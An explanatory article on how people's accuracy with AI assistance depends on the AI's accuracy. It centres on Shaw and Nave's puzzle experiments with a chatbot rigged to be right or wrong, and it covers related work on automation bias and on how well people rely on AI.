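# When people rely on AI to reason, how far does their performance depend on the quality of the AI?

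## How people take advice from AI systems, and how the results are scored

AI-assisted reasoning means answering a question or making a decision with an AI system's answer available, while keeping the final say. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners work this way, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot something before making up their mind. Suppose a student is solving a puzzle with a chatbot open. A notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much is the pen? The answer that first comes to mind is 20 cents, which is wrong because the notebook alone would then cost $2.20. The pen costs 10 cents. If the chatbot answers 20 cents, with a short and confident explanation, the student can accept that answer or do the sum herself and enter a different one.

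In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on puzzles of this kind, with 1,372 participants in total. They secretly set a chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They claim that the more people rely on an AI system, the more their accuracy rises when its answers are right and falls when they are wrong. They think this shows both the promise of very capable AI and a structural vulnerability in how people use it.

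The paper's wording is "as reliance increases, performance tracks AI quality". AI quality here is the share of the AI's answers that are correct on the task at hand. In the graph supporting this claim, reliance is the share of puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot. Opening the chatbot doesn't always mean taking its answer, since a participant may read the reply and reject it.

### Adopting and overriding

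Reliance more usually means the behaviour of adopting the AI's answer, and trust is the attitude that may or may not lie behind it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. With ten seconds left, the student may well type the AI's answer of 20 cents without believing it.

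An override is a final answer that differs from the AI's. Whether adopting or overriding the AI's answer is a mistake depends on whether the AI was right, so the student's puzzle has four possible outcomes.

| | She adopts the chatbot's answer | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer is 10 cents (right) | Her answer is right | Under-reliance: her answer is wrong |
| The chatbot's answer is 20 cents (wrong) | Over-reliance: her answer is wrong | Her answer is right only if she finds 10 cents herself |

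Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but on an open-ended puzzle a person can reject one wrong answer and give another. The student may sense that 20 cents is wrong and type 15, which is also wrong. Shaw and Nave call this a failed override.

It takes several puzzles to show whether someone is good at judging the AI's answers. This skill, called discrimination, means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate it with ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times. Someone who adopts all ten answers scores 70%. Someone who adopts seven and overrides three scores 100% if the overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but 40% if they all fall on right answers, even though the amount of reliance is the same.

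Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. Two groups could use the same AI over a longer series and both score 60%, even if one adopted only 30% of its answers, all of them right, and the other adopted 90% and overrode only right answers. A designer who saw only that score would not know whether to encourage people to rely on the AI more or less.

Shaw and Nave also distinguish cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. Offloading is handing part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, while still reasoning about the result. Surrender is adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. Participants' answers don't show how much they scrutinized the AI's answer. When a participant has opened the chatbot and its answer is wrong, Shaw and Nave count adopting that answer as surrender and overriding it with a correct one as offloading. A student who worked through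 the chatbot's explanation but made the same mistake would therefore be counted as having surrendered. The count measures over-reliance, and surrender is the explanation they propose for it.

### Three scores

A study of AI-assisted reasoning needs three scores on the same questions. Unaided accuracy is how often people are right without the AI. AI accuracy is how often the AI is right on its own. Assisted accuracy is how often people's final answers are right when the AI is available.

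Suppose the student's class scores 70% with the chatbot. If the class would have scored 50% alone and the chatbot 90%, the chatbot has helped, but the class has gained only 20 of the 40 points it could have gained by copying the chatbot's answers. If the class would have scored 80% alone and the chatbot 60%, the chatbot has lowered the class's score. Nobody can tell these cases apart without the unaided score. Without the AI's own score, a study can report a gain over unaided people and miss that the AI would have done better by itself. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the magazine In-Mind, gives an example from lung scans. Experienced radiologists reached the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases and an AI system in 80%, but doctors working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone. A study that only compares people with the AI, with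 no assisted score, doesn't show how people perform when they can see the AI's answer and have the final say.

Complementarity means that a person assisted by an AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The student would show it if she solved five puzzles in ten alone, the chatbot solved seven, and she solved eight with its help. To reach eight, she has to correct at least one of the chatbot's errors, and more than one if she also rejects any of its right answers. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the assisted person be more accurate than the AI alone. A person who is more accurate than the AI to begin with could meet that standard even if using the AI made her less accurate.

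An experiment from the 1990s has all three scores. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes giving 80 undergraduates a simulated cockpit with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more, so it was right 88% of the time. Its users knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Unaided students responded correctly to 83.68% of events and assisted students to 88.67%. The assisted students scored two thirds of a percentage point higher than the aid, which technically meets the definition of complementarity. Skitka concludes, more sensibly, that people performed almost exactly at the aid's own level.

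The average combines two opposite effects. Assisted students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no alert, while unaided students missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted them. An inflated opinion of the aid's record does not explain this reliance, because the students guessed that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%.

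It therefore helps to split assisted accuracy by whether the AI was right. The accuracy gap is assisted accuracy when the AI is right minus assisted accuracy when it is wrong. If people copied every answer, the gap would be 100 percentage points, and if they ignored the AI it would be about zero, provided the questions it got right and wrong were equally hard. In ordinary use, an AI may well fail on the harder questions, where people would also do worse without it, and some of the gap would then not come from reliance. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by randomizing, puzzle by puzzle, whether the chatbot would be right.

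Researchers can measure unaided performance either by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's, or by testing a separate group without the AI. Asking first shows which people changed their answers after seeing the AI's. But Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then anchor on their first guess, and that in many real decisions, people don't make a separate judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

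### A floor and a ceiling

A person's performance without AI can set a floor or a ceiling on their performance with it. The argument for a floor is that people can ignore the AI's advice. A student solving puzzles with a chatbot should do no worse than she would alone, provided she catches its errors on the puzzles she could have solved herself. People who want a human in the loop, meaning a person with the power to override an AI's recommendations, are relying on this floor.

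The ceiling comes from people rejecting or misusing good advice. If an AI gets 95 of 100 questions right, and a student replaces ten of the right answers with wrong ones and catches none of the five errors, she scores 85. A better AI will not bring her to 100 while she keeps overriding right answers. In-Mind uses the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it, for this habit and attributes it mostly to the wish to contribute something. The same person can also lose the floor by adopting some of the AI's wrong answers while rejecting some of its right ones.

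Shaw and Nave claim that when people rely on AI, their own ability no longer sets a minimum for their performance. Someone who adopts every answer gets the AI's score, whatever she could have done alone. Shaw and Nave's participants went some way in that direction in the first experiment, scoring about 15 percentage points below the unaided group on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. In Skitka's cockpit study, people with an automated aid did better on average than people without one, but worse when the aid was wrong, so a good overall score is poor evidence that people are catching errors.

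### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Psychologists who studied automation worried first about the harm from relying on faulty aids. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka wrote about automation bias, the errors people make because they follow an automated aid (errors of commission) or stop looking for what it misses (errors of omission). A year later Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, from disuse, meaning its neglect or underuse, which they blamed largely on false alarms. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reported complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Research on statistical forecasting examined whether people use advice that is better than their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people predict how well business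 students would do, then stake a bonus on either their own forecasts or those of a more accurate statistical model. People who had watched the model at work were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat them, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out that participants in the 2015 study who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster, so the study did not prove that people dislike algorithms in general, as later writers often claimed. In one of their own experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw a suggested figure. They moved 45% of the way toward it when they believed that an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they believed that it came from other people. This preference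 for algorithms was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who make forecasts regularly, and their accuracy suffered as a result.

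## The experiments that found accuracy following the AI's accuracy

Shaw and Nave let people decide, puzzle by puzzle, whether to ask an AI, whereas the students in Skitka's cockpit study got their aid's prompts whether they wanted them or not. They put a chat window beside each puzzle and told participants to use it as much or as little as they liked. The window ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the model's ability hardly mattered because the researchers had decided in advance what it would answer.

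### Seven puzzles and a chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short sums, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), a study of an economic game, includes a typical one. The tall members of an athletics team win three times as many medals as the short members, and the team has won 60. How many did the short members win? Many people divide 60 by three and answer 20. The correct answer is 15, because the tall members won three quarters of the medals and the short members won one quarter. Participants in online studies have often seen the original puzzles before, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded ones.

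For each puzzle, the chatbot was randomly given one of two hidden prompts. One told it to give the right answer and the other the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. On any other subject, the chatbot behaved normally. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw says participants could have talked to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards. He adds that they could have caught its errors with a little checking, as with the medals.

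Shaw thinks it matters that the chatbot was live and optional. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), he says that researchers who show people a ready-made "AI-generated answer" cannot see whether those people would have opened the chat or what they would have asked.

### With the chatbot and without it

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 359 participants were randomly assigned to work alone (121) or with access to the chatbot (238). Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles, both when it would give the right answer (54.4%) and when it would give the wrong one (52.8%). Once they had opened it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and still followed it 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

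The unaided group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The group with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right, a gain of about 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of about 14. Accuracy therefore differed by 39.5 points depending on whether the chatbot was right. On the Capitol Forum call, Nave said anyone would expect the gain from good advice. He emphasized the loss, which left people worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, and the rise in confidence that came with it.

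These scores cover every puzzle, including those on which participants never opened the chat. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents them as the results of consulting the AI, which makes the chatbot's influence on people who read its answers look much smaller than it was. When participants opened the chat, they were right 92.7% of the time if its answer was right and at most 20.2% of the time if it was wrong, because everyone who followed a wrong answer was wrong too. The accuracy gap on these puzzles was therefore more than 70 points.

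The same figures allow a rough estimate of people's accuracy on the puzzles where they did not consult the chatbot. For every 100 puzzles where the chatbot had the right answer, participants consulted it on 54.4 and got 92.7% of those right, or about 50. They got 71 right in all, so about 21 came from the 45.6 puzzles they tackled alone. That is 45%, almost exactly the score of the group with no chatbot. Having a chatbot available apparently did not affect people's accuracy on the puzzles where they didn't use it. There is also little sign that they saved it for puzzles they would have failed, since they would then have done better than the unaided group on the rest.

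Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for unaided participants. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since the assisted group solved about 51% of the puzzles across right and wrong advice together, roughly five points more than the unaided group. But the difference in confidence was 11.7 points, more than twice the difference in accuracy, and confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

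### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which came at a random point and measured their unaided accuracy. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and counted running out of time as a wrong answer. The other 257 had no limit. Unaided accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. Participants with the limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles and the others on 53.9%, although the theory had led the researchers to expect that time pressure would increase its use.

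The researchers then separated the 315 people who had opened the chatbot at least twice from the 170 who had opened it once or never. The rare users did about as well as people without the chatbot, whether its answer was right or wrong. The frequent users' scores depended heavily on whether its answer was right. With no time limit, they solved 80.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

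Shaw and Nave have thin evidence for their conclusion that an accurate AI protects people from the effects of time pressure. On puzzles where the chatbot was right, time pressure lowered frequent users' accuracy by about nine points and rare users' by more than 17. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Across all participants, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on unaided puzzles and on puzzles where the chatbot was right. The data do support the narrower claim that frequent users with 30 seconds and correct advice did far better, at 71.3%, than people with unlimited time and no advice.

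The third experiment tested whether people would catch more of the chatbot's errors if they had a reason to. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 had neither pay for right answers nor feedback. Among people who opened the chatbot, those with pay and feedback overrode 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were not simply more suspicious of it. Among frequent users, the accuracy gap was about 44 points with pay and feedback, compared with about 50 without.

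The table gives the main scores in percent. In the second and third experiments, the unaided figure comes from the one puzzle each participant answered without the chatbot, so it is less precise than the others.

| Experiment and condition | Assisted participants | Unaided | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 39.5 |
| Second, no time limit | Frequent users | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 | 59.6 |
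| Second, 30 seconds | Frequent users | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 | 59.2 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | All | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | Frequent users | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 | 50.4 |
| Third, pay and feedback | All | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Third, pay and feedback | Frequent users | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 | 44.2 |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy on wrong-advice puzzles by about 15 points, but they look less like a remedy given that they raised unaided accuracy by about 22. Compared with working alone, the drop in accuracy from wrong advice grew from 11.7 points to 18.7 when people received pay and feedback, while the gain from right advice shrank from 26.1 points to 16.8. People who were trying harder could solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they had less to gain from a right answer and more to lose from a wrong one. That probably accounts for some of the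 extra overrides too, since it is easier to reject the AI's answer of 20 medals after working out that the answer is 15. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system would help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong, and the paid group's results still fell well short of that standard.

Because participants received pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the change. Feedback showed participants who had copied a wrong answer that the chatbot makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave reason that if people deferred to the chatbot only because they believed it was accurate, this should have weakened their deference, and they take the remaining gap as a sign of something deeper. But over seven puzzles, someone who asked the chatbot about half the time would have seen only one or two such errors, which is little evidence compared with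 years of hearing about ChatGPT.

### The pooled result and the usage curve

In the pooled analysis of 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, which includes a small online sample that repeated the first experiment, the odds of a right answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so this doesn't mean people gave 16 times as many right answers. In the first experiment the odds were about 2.4 to 1 when the chatbot was right and about 0.46 to 1 when it was wrong, a ratio of roughly five. The figure of 16 comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect for a particular person on a particular puzzle. Differences between people and between puzzles make the effect look smaller in the raw percentages. Shaw and Nave also report an effect size, Cohen's *h*, of 0.82, which is the distance between two proportions after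 each proportion *p* is transformed to 2 arcsin √*p*. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. By either measure the effect held in every condition, with an odds ratio of about 14 under time pressure and 11 with pay and feedback.

When Shaw and Nave say that performance tracks AI quality as reliance increases, they are describing a graph of these pooled data. The horizontal axis shows the share of puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot. Two curves start at the unaided score and show that, as use increases, accuracy rises when the chatbot was right and falls when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this a dose–response relationship, a medical term for a larger dose of a drug having a larger effect.

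Some of that pattern is arithmetic. Advice that nobody reads cannot change anyone's answer, so the curves have to start together, and they have to separate as long as people who read the advice tend to take it. Let *u* be the share of puzzles on which someone opens the chatbot, *a* her accuracy on the rest, and *r* and *w* her accuracy after reading right and wrong advice. Then:

- accuracy when the chatbot is right = (1 − *u*)*a* + *ur*
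- accuracy when the chatbot is wrong = (1 − *u*)*a* + *uw*
- accuracy gap = *u*(*r* − *w*)

In the first experiment, *r* was about 0.93 and *w* was at most 0.20. With those values, the formula predicts no gap for someone who never asks the AI, a gap of about 36 points for someone who asks half the time, and about 73 points for someone who always asks. At the average level of use, it predicts about 39 points, and the observed gap was 39.5. The curves were almost certain to separate, so the informative part of the graph is how steeply they do, which reflects the high rate at which people adopted what they read.

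The graph also can't show what would happen if a given person consulted the chatbot more, because participants chose how often to use it, and those who used it often differed from the others. In the second experiment, frequent users trusted AI more than rare users did, although the two groups did equally well on an intelligence test. A rare user who had to read the chatbot's answer on every puzzle might well reject more answers than the frequent users did. To find out, researchers could show the chat window on a random share of puzzles and vary that share from person to person.

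Access to the chatbot in the first experiment was randomized, as was whether its answer to each puzzle was right, so those comparisons support causal conclusions. Having the option to ask this chatbot raised people's accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

### Who followed wrong advice

After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Trust made the most difference. In the pooled data, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds ratio between right and wrong advice by 2.81. Each standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied it by 0.83, and each of fluid intelligence by 0.69, so people who scored higher on either depended less on whether the chatbot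 was right.

People can avoid a chatbot's errors in at least two ways, by not opening it or by rejecting its wrong answers, and the first experiment gives some idea of who did which. People with a high need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, but once they had opened it they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers, although they were in the pooled data. People with high fluid intelligence were better at rejecting wrong answers after reading them. An increase of one standard deviation in fluid intelligence cut the odds of following a wrong answer to about a quarter, presumably because these people could more easily solve the puzzle and notice the discrepancy.

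The result for trust should be read more cautiously, because Shaw and Nave measured trust only after people had finished the puzzles. Someone who has just accepted a chatbot's answer on five of seven puzzles may report trusting AI partly because she accepted those answers. In the paid condition of the third experiment, participants had also just learned from feedback how well the chatbot's answers had worked for them. Measuring trust a week before the puzzles would have avoided the problem.

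### Surrender, offloading and a third system

Shaw and Nave explain these findings with Tri-System Theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, as Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning that takes place outside the brain in an AI system. System 2 stays active during offloading, while in surrender a person has at most a brief intuitive reaction before adopting System 3's answer. The theory also allows for mixed routes, such as checking the AI's answer and then adopting it. It differs from older accounts of tools mainly in proposing that having an AI within easy reach changes when people bother to use the other two systems.

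When participants opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted 73.2% of responses as surrender (adopting the answer), 19.7% as offloading (overriding it with the correct one) and 7.1% as failed overrides. Pay and feedback lowered surrender to 57.9% and raised offloading to 37.1%. Under time pressure, offloading fell to 6.2% and failed overrides rose to 13.8%, so hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer often failed to find the correct one.

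Nave, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, calls this "a very clear method of measuring cognitive surrender". But the count measures only over-reliance, and the tempting errors make it especially hard to tell what caused it. A participant might read the medals puzzle, settle on 20, open the chatbot to check, and find that it agrees. The count would include her even though she reached 20 on her own and so surrendered nothing.

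Many of the people who answered wrongly after reading wrong advice would probably have done so without it. In the first experiment, 54% of unaided answers were wrong, and most people who fail these puzzles make the same error. After people read wrong advice, at least 80% of answers were wrong. If those who asked for advice would otherwise have done about as well as the unaided group, the wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly a quarter of the puzzles where people read it, and they would have been wrong anyway on most of the rest. Shaw and Nave could have separated these cases by asking participants for an answer before they opened the chat, or by having the chatbot sometimes give a wrong answer that nobody would think of alone, such as 37 medals.

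The label "offloading" also fits awkwardly. A participant who rejects the chatbot's answer of 20 and works out 15 herself has offloaded nothing. One who reads the right answer, checks it and enters it has offloaded as the theory defines it, but the count excludes her because it leaves out cases where the chatbot was right. The 73.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often people who use AI stop thinking.

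Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the distinction. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why students retained less mathematics with generative AI, when calculators and search engines had not led to a similar decline. According to the paper, students still had to reason for themselves with the older tools, whereas a chatbot can do the reasoning for them. This explanation is plausible, but it again relies on inferring a state of mind from a result.

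The experiments also don't establish whether any of this is specific to AI. Teddy Downey, who hosted the Capitol Forum call, asked whether people surrender similarly to human experts. Nave replied that no human is as effortless to consult or as constantly available. That may well explain why people ask an AI so often, but it explains little about what they do with the answer. None of the three experiments tested the same answers from a person or the back of a textbook, so the results are compatible with the older and simpler idea that people tend to believe a source that seems competent.

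### Beyond the seven puzzles

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used a single kind of reasoning task, in controlled conditions and in one short session, so they could not observe people learning over weeks which of an AI's answers to trust. They suggest that personal accountability might change the results and want to see field studies. Shaw described the experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and said that medical, legal and educational settings should come next.

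The chatbot was also far less accurate than the ones people know. It was wrong on half of the puzzles, by design, and nobody warned the participants. People who had learned from experience that ChatGPT can do simple sums had some reason to trust this chatbot, and they had few puzzles in which to discover that it was less accurate. An even split is a sensible way to measure the effects of right and wrong advice with equal precision, but the average assisted score in these experiments applies only to an AI that is right half the time.

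The choice of errors could push the results in either direction. These errors match a person's first intuition, so they are easier to accept than random ones, but anyone who doubted the answer could check it in seconds. A wrong claim about a drug interaction or a point of law may look no more suspicious but take an hour to check, so people could do worse with such claims than they did with the medals.

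Shaw and Nave dated their manuscript January 2026, and in November Shaw's faculty page, The Wharton School's *Steven Shaw*, still listed it without a journal. The second and third experiments repeated the first experiment's main finding with new participants, which supports it better than a single study could, although the same team ran all three on the same kind of puzzle.

A different team, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), has since tested part of the claim on other questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports their five experiments with 3,132 people. They devised difficult questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong, and they let participants decline to answer. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to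 3%, cut accuracy from 27% to 9%, and nearly doubled confidence.

People became just as unwilling to suspend judgment when the advice appeared automatically as when they had asked for it. This partly answers the worry about self-selection in the usage curve, because it suggests that wrong advice also influences people who don't seek it. But Marcoccia and colleagues could test only the falling curve, because their advice was always wrong. Money for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped, as incentives had in the third experiment with the puzzles. Participants asked for less advice, followed less of it and were more accurate, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI. Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not offer that response, so a participant who distrusted the chatbot's answer of 20 but could not find the correct answer, 15, could record her doubt only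 by giving another wrong number.

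## How assisted accuracy depends on the AI and on the person

Most people use AI systems that are right far more often than Shaw and Nave's chatbot was. With a little algebra, we can use the published scores to estimate how well people would do with a chatbot of any accuracy. The same algebra shows how much of the claim that "performance tracks AI quality" required an experiment to establish.

### A straight line from two scores

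Let *q* be AI quality, *r* people's accuracy on the questions where the AI is right, and *w* their accuracy on those where it is wrong. Here *r* and *w* cover every question, whether or not anyone opened the chat, whereas in the earlier formula for the usage curve they covered only puzzles on which someone had read the chatbot's answer.

Suppose a chatbot is right on 70 questions out of 100. A student with access to it gets 80% of those 70 right, which makes 56, and 30% of the other 30, which makes nine. Her score is 65. In general:

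- assisted accuracy = *rq* + *w*(1 − *q*) = *w* + (*r* − *w*)*q*

The accuracy gap, *r* − *w*, is therefore the slope of the straight line relating a person's score to the AI's accuracy. The student's gap is 50 points, so a chatbot that was right ten points more often would raise her score by five points. As long as her behaviour doesn't change, her score can't fall below *w*, her score with a chatbot that is always wrong, or rise above *r*, her score with one that is always right.

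If *r* is 1 and *w* is 0, the formula reduces to *q*, so her accuracy equals the AI's. A slope of zero means that her score doesn't depend on the AI's quality, usually because she ignores it. Shaw and Nave's rare users had a slope close to zero. Without pay or feedback, they solved 47.6% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 41.9% when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. A slope of zero is good only if the score is high, as it would be for a student who could solve every question herself, and always did, and so scored 100%.

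### When the AI helps, and when it does better alone

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *r* was 0.710 and *w* was 0.315, so the line is 0.315 + 0.395*q*. Advice helps on average once the line rises above people's unaided accuracy, *a*, which happens at *q* = (*a* − *w*)/(*r* − *w*). The AI alone does better than people using it once *q* rises above the line, at *q* = *w*/(1 − *r* + *w*). The table gives both values of *q* for three groups, along with the score each group would reach with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time.

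| Group | Assisted accuracy | Advice helps above | AI alone is better above | Score with a 90% chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone with access | 0.315 + 0.395*q* | 36% | 52% | 67% |
| Third experiment, frequent users, no pay or feedback | 0.268 + 0.504*q* | 31% | 54% | 72% |
| Third experiment, frequent users, pay and feedback | 0.406 + 0.442*q* | 53% | 73% | 80% |

A chatbot could help even while being wrong almost two times out of three, because people on their own failed more than half of these puzzles. They therefore gained more from a right answer than they lost from a wrong one.

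If the chatbot's accuracy were between 36% and 52%, the assisted group would beat both the chatbot and the unaided group by at most four points, a result called complementarity. Above 52%, people would do better to copy every answer. With a chatbot that was 90% accurate, they would score 23 points below it, and even with a perfect chatbot they would reach only 71%. Most of the shortfall with a perfect chatbot comes from the puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

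Pay and feedback moved the point at which the AI does better alone from 54% to 73%. Motivated people were worth keeping in the loop with a considerably better chatbot. They also needed a better chatbot before its advice was any use to them, 53% rather than 31%, because they did better alone. (The unaided scores behind those two figures come from everyone in each condition, not only the frequent users.)

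Research on older kinds of automation found a higher break-even point. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that aids less than 70% accurate tend to leave people worse off than no aid. It also describes a fault-spotting aid that improved performance even though it was right only 70% of the time. The formula shows why no single threshold holds everywhere. If people score 80% alone, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice, the AI must be right more than 75% of the time to help them.

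These figures are calculated from published averages, and sampling error alone could move most of them by several points. They also depend on the assumption that people would treat a chatbot that was right 90% of the time exactly as they treated one that was right half the time.

### Relying more and relying well

Schoeffer and colleagues approach the same question by counting overrides. They consider yes-or-no decisions and an AI that does better than chance. When a person adopts a right answer, both she and the AI score a point. She alone scores when she overrides a wrong answer, and the AI alone scores when she overrides a right one. Subtract one total from the other, and the shared points cancel:

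- assisted accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

Schoeffer and colleagues analyze a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which people adopted 85.9% of an AI's answers. The participants overrode wrong answers in 4.1% of all decisions and right answers in 10.0% of all decisions, so their accuracy was 61.5%, about six points below the AI's.

The identity also holds for open-ended puzzles if overriding a wrong answer counts only when the person finds the right one. In every 100 puzzles with a chatbot that is 90% accurate, people would correct about three of its ten errors but miss about 26 of the 90 puzzles it had solved, which accounts for the 23-point shortfall.

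A person therefore needs more correct overrides than wrong ones to beat the AI. In the example of the ten decisions, the AI is right on seven. If the student overrides three answers at random, on average 2.1 of them will have been right and 0.9 wrong, so her expected score is 58%. Overriding fewer answers at random brings her expected score closer to 70% but not above it, and overriding all ten gives her 30%. If she chooses her three overrides with some skill and catches two errors, she scores 80%.

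For an AI of quality *q* and a person who adopts a share *A* of its answers, Schoeffer and colleagues' range of attainable accuracy runs from |*A* + *q* − 1| to 1 − |*A* − *q*|. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, it looks like this:

| Share of answers adopted | Lowest possible score | Expected score without discrimination | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
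| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The share of the AI's answers that a person adopts sets the range of accuracy she can reach, and how well she chooses which ones to adopt determines where in that range she falls. Someone who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones should adopt all of them. Someone who adopts fewer than 40% cannot beat this AI, however well she chooses. To beat an AI that is 90% accurate, she would have to adopt more than 80%.

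Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance from 0, the lowest possible accuracy in the row, to 1, the highest. The score needs careful interpretation because, by their formula, a person who chose at random which answers to adopt would get 0.7 if she adopted 20% of this AI's answers but 0.3 if she adopted 90%.

In a small study, luck can also look like skill. If the student adopts seven of the ten answers at random, she has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI.

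The accuracy gap is a poor measure of how well a person relies on AI. On yes-or-no questions, *r* is the share of right answers a person adopts, and *w* is the share of wrong answers they reject. The gap equals their adoption rate for right answers plus their adoption rate for wrong answers, minus one. Suppose one student adopts 60% of the AI's answers whether they are right or wrong, and another adopts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Both have a gap of 20 points, but with an AI that is right 70% of the time, the first scores 54% and the second 84%. A teacher could shrink the gap by persuading both students to ignore the AI, but that would be a mistake for anyone who does worse alone.

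### Whether people treat a better AI differently

The straight line depends on *r* and *w* staying put as AI quality changes, and several experiments suggest that they move.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot. Over the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, consistently helpful chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, helpful chatbots persuaded them 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. So people who find out that an AI is bad are partly protected from its errors, and their accuracy falls less steeply as a poor AI gets worse. If they never find out, their accuracy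 keeps falling with the AI's, roughly in a straight line.

Showing people the AI's confidence also changes what they do. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely really were true. Each stated probability therefore works like an AI of known quality. People were right 62% of the time when the estimate was 50%, 64% when it was 57%, and 79% when it was 81%. Their accuracy rose with AI quality, slowly at first and then faster. Above about 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement rated certain to be true than on one rated 50% likely.

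Agarwal and colleagues then used the curve to predict how new participants would do under five ways of sharing the work with the AI. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. Assisted accuracy can therefore be predictable even though people change their behaviour, if they know how reliable each answer is.

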